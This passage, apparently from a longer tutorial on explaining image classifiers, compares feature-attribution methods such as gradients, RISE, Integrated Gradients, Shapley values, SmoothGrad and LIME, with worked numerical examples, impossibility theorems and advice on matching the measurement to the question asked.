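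More disagreements appear when several inputs can each support the output. Let the output be $1-e^{-5(x_1+\dots+x_n)}$, with every input equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. Each input then gets these scores:

| Method | One input | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.034 | 0.0002 | about 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 0 |
| RISE, visible minus hidden, $p=1/2$ | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
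| Integrated Gradients | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Shapley value | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

With one input, only the gradient differs from the other methods. As inputs are added, first leave-one-out and then RISE fails to detect the shared evidence, as in the dog examples, while Integrated Gradients still divides the credit equally. These values are exact, so neither noise nor a faulty method explains the differences. Someone who compared Integrated Gradients with RISE on the ten-input model might conclude that the evidence found by Integrated Gradients was not real. Showing only a tenth of the inputs would raise the RISE difference to 0.39 and reveal that the two methods disagreed because RISE had missed the shared evidence.

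A levelled-off probability does less harm to a gradient map than one might expect from these numbers. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability $P$ is $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. At $P=0.999$ this factor makes every gradient tiny, but it shrinks them all equally, so the ranking of regions stays the same. The ranking can change when units inside the network level off for some regions and not for others. This can also affect Grad-CAM, which takes its gradients from the intact picture.

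Masking can also miss something that the gradient detects. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so replacing an input of 1 with 0 does not change the output, even though the gradient at $x=1$ is $-\pi$. Replacing it with 0.5 would change the output to 1. A disagreement between masking and the gradient is therefore not automatically evidence against the gradient.

A strong response to masking can also mean different things. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares a picture with a version that differs in one factor, such as the background. It reveals both gradually from the same blank state and tracks the difference between their outputs. If the two complete pictures give different outputs, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete pictures give nearly the same output, any earlier difference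 counts as fragility. On photographs with swapped backgrounds, changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Fragility grew more than fourfold, while evidence barely changed.

RISE also averages over partly hidden pictures, so a region can get a high score even if hiding it alone doesn't change the model's output on the complete picture. But "fragility" is a misleading name for some of these cases. In the photograph of two dogs, each dog's leave-one-out score is zero, so its effect in partly hidden pictures would count as fragility, even though the model uses that dog. The paper acknowledges that the label doesn't identify the cause.

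### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all approximate the network with a linear model $g$. Each method chooses the model that minimises an average error over altered copies of the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the random alteration and $\ell$ is the error. The methods differ in the alterations they use, which define a neighbourhood around the input, and in whether $g$ must match the network's output or its slope.

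| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slope |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Output |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled down very slightly | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature altered at a time | Output |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of features hidden | Output |

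RISE is not one of the eight methods, but when the cells are independent, a corrected RISE map is also a linear fit, so it belongs in the last row. Grad-CAM does not fit the framework.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as great as the best linear model's largest error over all inputs. If the network is linear, that error is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't show that the second neighbourhood matters in practice.

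In one experiment, they trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 cases, they altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should change the output little if the explanation is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A deletion test that uses zeros therefore favours masking methods partly because it alters inputs in much the same way as they do.

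For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, as SmoothGrad and the plain gradient do. Masking gives each weight multiplied by its input. That product is the right answer for a user who wants to know what removing a region would do, so the difference is a reason to reject masking only if the user wants the weights.

Two methods can also turn out to be the same measurement. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. They prove that its expected result is identical to SmoothGrad's if both use the same noise. When the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, both give feature $i$ the score

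$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the noisy input. This is a regression slope, and for Gaussian noise it equals the average gradient.

The results of SmoothGrad and C-LIME depend on the amount of noise. For $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, both methods give 0.038 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.77 when it is 0.5, because the wider noise reaches the steep part of the curve. The methods can also differ when they use few samples. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows as $\log d$ for SmoothGrad and $d \log d$ for C-LIME, where $d$ is the number of features. In experiments, both needed far fewer samples than these guarantees require, and SmoothGrad converged with fewer than C-LIME.

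Agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore adds no independent support for either. Other related methods can agree for similar reasons, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that the field's usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. SmoothGrad need not match RISE or the usual LIME for images, however, because those methods hide whole regions instead of adding noise.

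### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's score shows how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score of its own function.

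A single feature is enough to show the problem. Under completeness, its score must equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is 1 for both $x$ and $4x-3x^2$, since both functions go from 0 to 1. But raising the input to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.77, so a user who sees only the score can't tell which way the output will move.

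The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the model could have almost any shape, as a neural network can. Under these assumptions, any rule that infers local behaviour from the score alone does no better than guessing in the worst case, where its rate of correct detections cannot exceed its rate of false alarms.

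The worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The image tests varied single pixels, so they show little about regions the size of a RISE cell.

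The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns small changes, not the removal of a feature, and the plain gradient is provably reliable when the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't cover RISE, because RISE scores don't add up to the change in output, but RISE could still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues name it among the methods whose reliability nobody has established mathematically.

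Their alternative is to define the question and run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such cases without false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it is the same idea as masking the disputed region and observing the result.

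Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set an even weaker requirement. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other data that the explained prediction alone would allow. For tabular data, gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change to the function near the input can give the gradient any value without affecting the model's other predictions. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast they can change. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. The uninformative methods remain uninformative even if they explain any finite number of cases instead of one.

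Günther and colleagues call an altered input that gets a different answer a weak counterfactual, and a masked picture whose label changes is one example. They prove that nothing certain can be inferred from one such input about similar inputs unless the model's complexity is limited. This is a reason to repeat the test with the mask shifted by a few pixels and the filling slightly varied. If the original label returns, the first result was specific to that masked picture. Their standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty and ignores what it makes unlikely. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging.

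### Why this class, or why this class and not that one

In the husky photograph, a user may want to know why the network chose "husky", or why it chose "husky" and not "malamute". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, call the first question pointwise and the second contrastive. They also distinguish questions about a class, such as "husky", from questions about a group, such as "dog". Suppose each region adds the following amounts to the class scores:

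| Region | Husky score | Malamute score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A map of the husky score ranks the fur first and the eyes last, while a map contrasting husky with malamute highlights only the eyes. Neither map can serve as a reference for the other because they explain different things. If the user wants to know why the network didn't answer "malamute", even a perfect map of the husky score would highlight the fur rather than the eyes.

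RISE can answer the contrastive question without new runs, because every masked run returns the probabilities of all classes. The output to use is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, which equals the difference between their class scores:

$$\log\frac{P_A}{P_B}=S_A-S_B$$

RISE is linear in the output, so the contrastive map is also one class's map minus the other's. For the group "dog", the output is the sum of the probabilities of all dog breeds. With Grad-CAM, the user has to take the gradient of the difference in scores before the method discards negative values, because subtracting two finished maps does not give the same result.

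The usual deletion score tracks only one class, so it can't properly test a contrastive map. Elisha and colleagues propose removing the highest-ranked regions and measuring the gap between the two classes' probabilities. This tests a contrastive map better, although a third class can still affect both probabilities.

### Averaging and training for agreement

One response to conflicting maps is to average them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that combines explanations to make the scores more stable. Averaging works well when the maps are noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as RISE maps from independent masks. With four such maps, the variance of the error falls to a quarter of its value for a single map. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example because every map uses the same bad filling, it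 falls only to 85% of that value.

Averaging different quantities is harder to justify. In the photograph of two dogs, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0 and the Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which isn't the result of any stated experiment. The average also depends on which methods someone includes. Averaging the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and RISE gives small changes three times as much weight as removal, because only RISE measures removal.

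An average will also appear to agree with the maps it came from. If two maps are uncorrelated and equally variable, each has a correlation of 0.71 with their average. A report that replaced the two maps with their average could therefore show a large gain in agreement without adding any information about the network.

Schwarzschild and colleagues instead changed the network, training it with a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as well as for wrong predictions. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

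Training for agreement made the networks more nearly linear, which would bring gradient-based and removal-based explanations closer together. Linearity is not the whole explanation, because another training method that made networks more linear hardly improved agreement. To check that the explanations were still meaningful, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On the electricity data, at least one random feature appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. This shows that the methods could still separate useless features from useful ones, but not that they ranked the useful ones correctly.

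Training for agreement may be sensible for someone who can choose a model and wants one that is simpler to explain. It can't settle a dispute about an existing model, because it produces a different one. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable.

Explanation methods can all agree and still be wrong about whether a feature matters. Consider $f(x)=1-\cos(2\pi x)$ at $x=1$, with a baseline of 0. The output is zero at both points, and the gradient at $x=1$ is zero. The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and masking with zero therefore all give a score of zero. So do SmoothGrad and C-LIME in expectation, because the curve is symmetric around $x=1$. But setting $x$ to 0.5 raises the output to 2. Averaging these methods would not reveal this dependence, and a penalty on disagreement would not make a network less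 likely to learn this function.

### Choosing by the question

The remaining way to respond to a disagreement is to decide what the user needs to know and choose the measurement that provides it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this for mathematical reasons, and Elisha and colleagues recommend it for the sake of users.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Would the answer survive without this region? | Hide it in the intact picture |
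| Is this region enough by itself? | Reveal it in a hidden picture |
| How much does it matter when other parts may be missing? | RISE difference or Shapley value |
| What would a slight change do? | Gradient |
| Why class A and not class B? | Any of these, applied to $\log(P_A/P_B)$ |

Choosing a measurement to fit the user's question differs from choosing the map that looks most convincing, because the model still determines the result. Narrowing the question can also make two measurements agree without changing the model. In an example from *GRANITE*, the output includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. Averaged over the data, revealing $x_1$ alone has no effect, but replacing $x_1$ in a complete input removes the whole term. If the user asks only about cases where $x_2=1$, both measurements give $3x_1$.

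Someone who chooses the question after seeing the maps can abuse this approach, because with enough questions, almost any map can be used to answer one of them. Writing the question down first is safer. For the husky, an engineer may want to know whether the network would still recognise the dog on grass. The most direct test is to make several versions of the image with grass in place of the snow and run the network on them.
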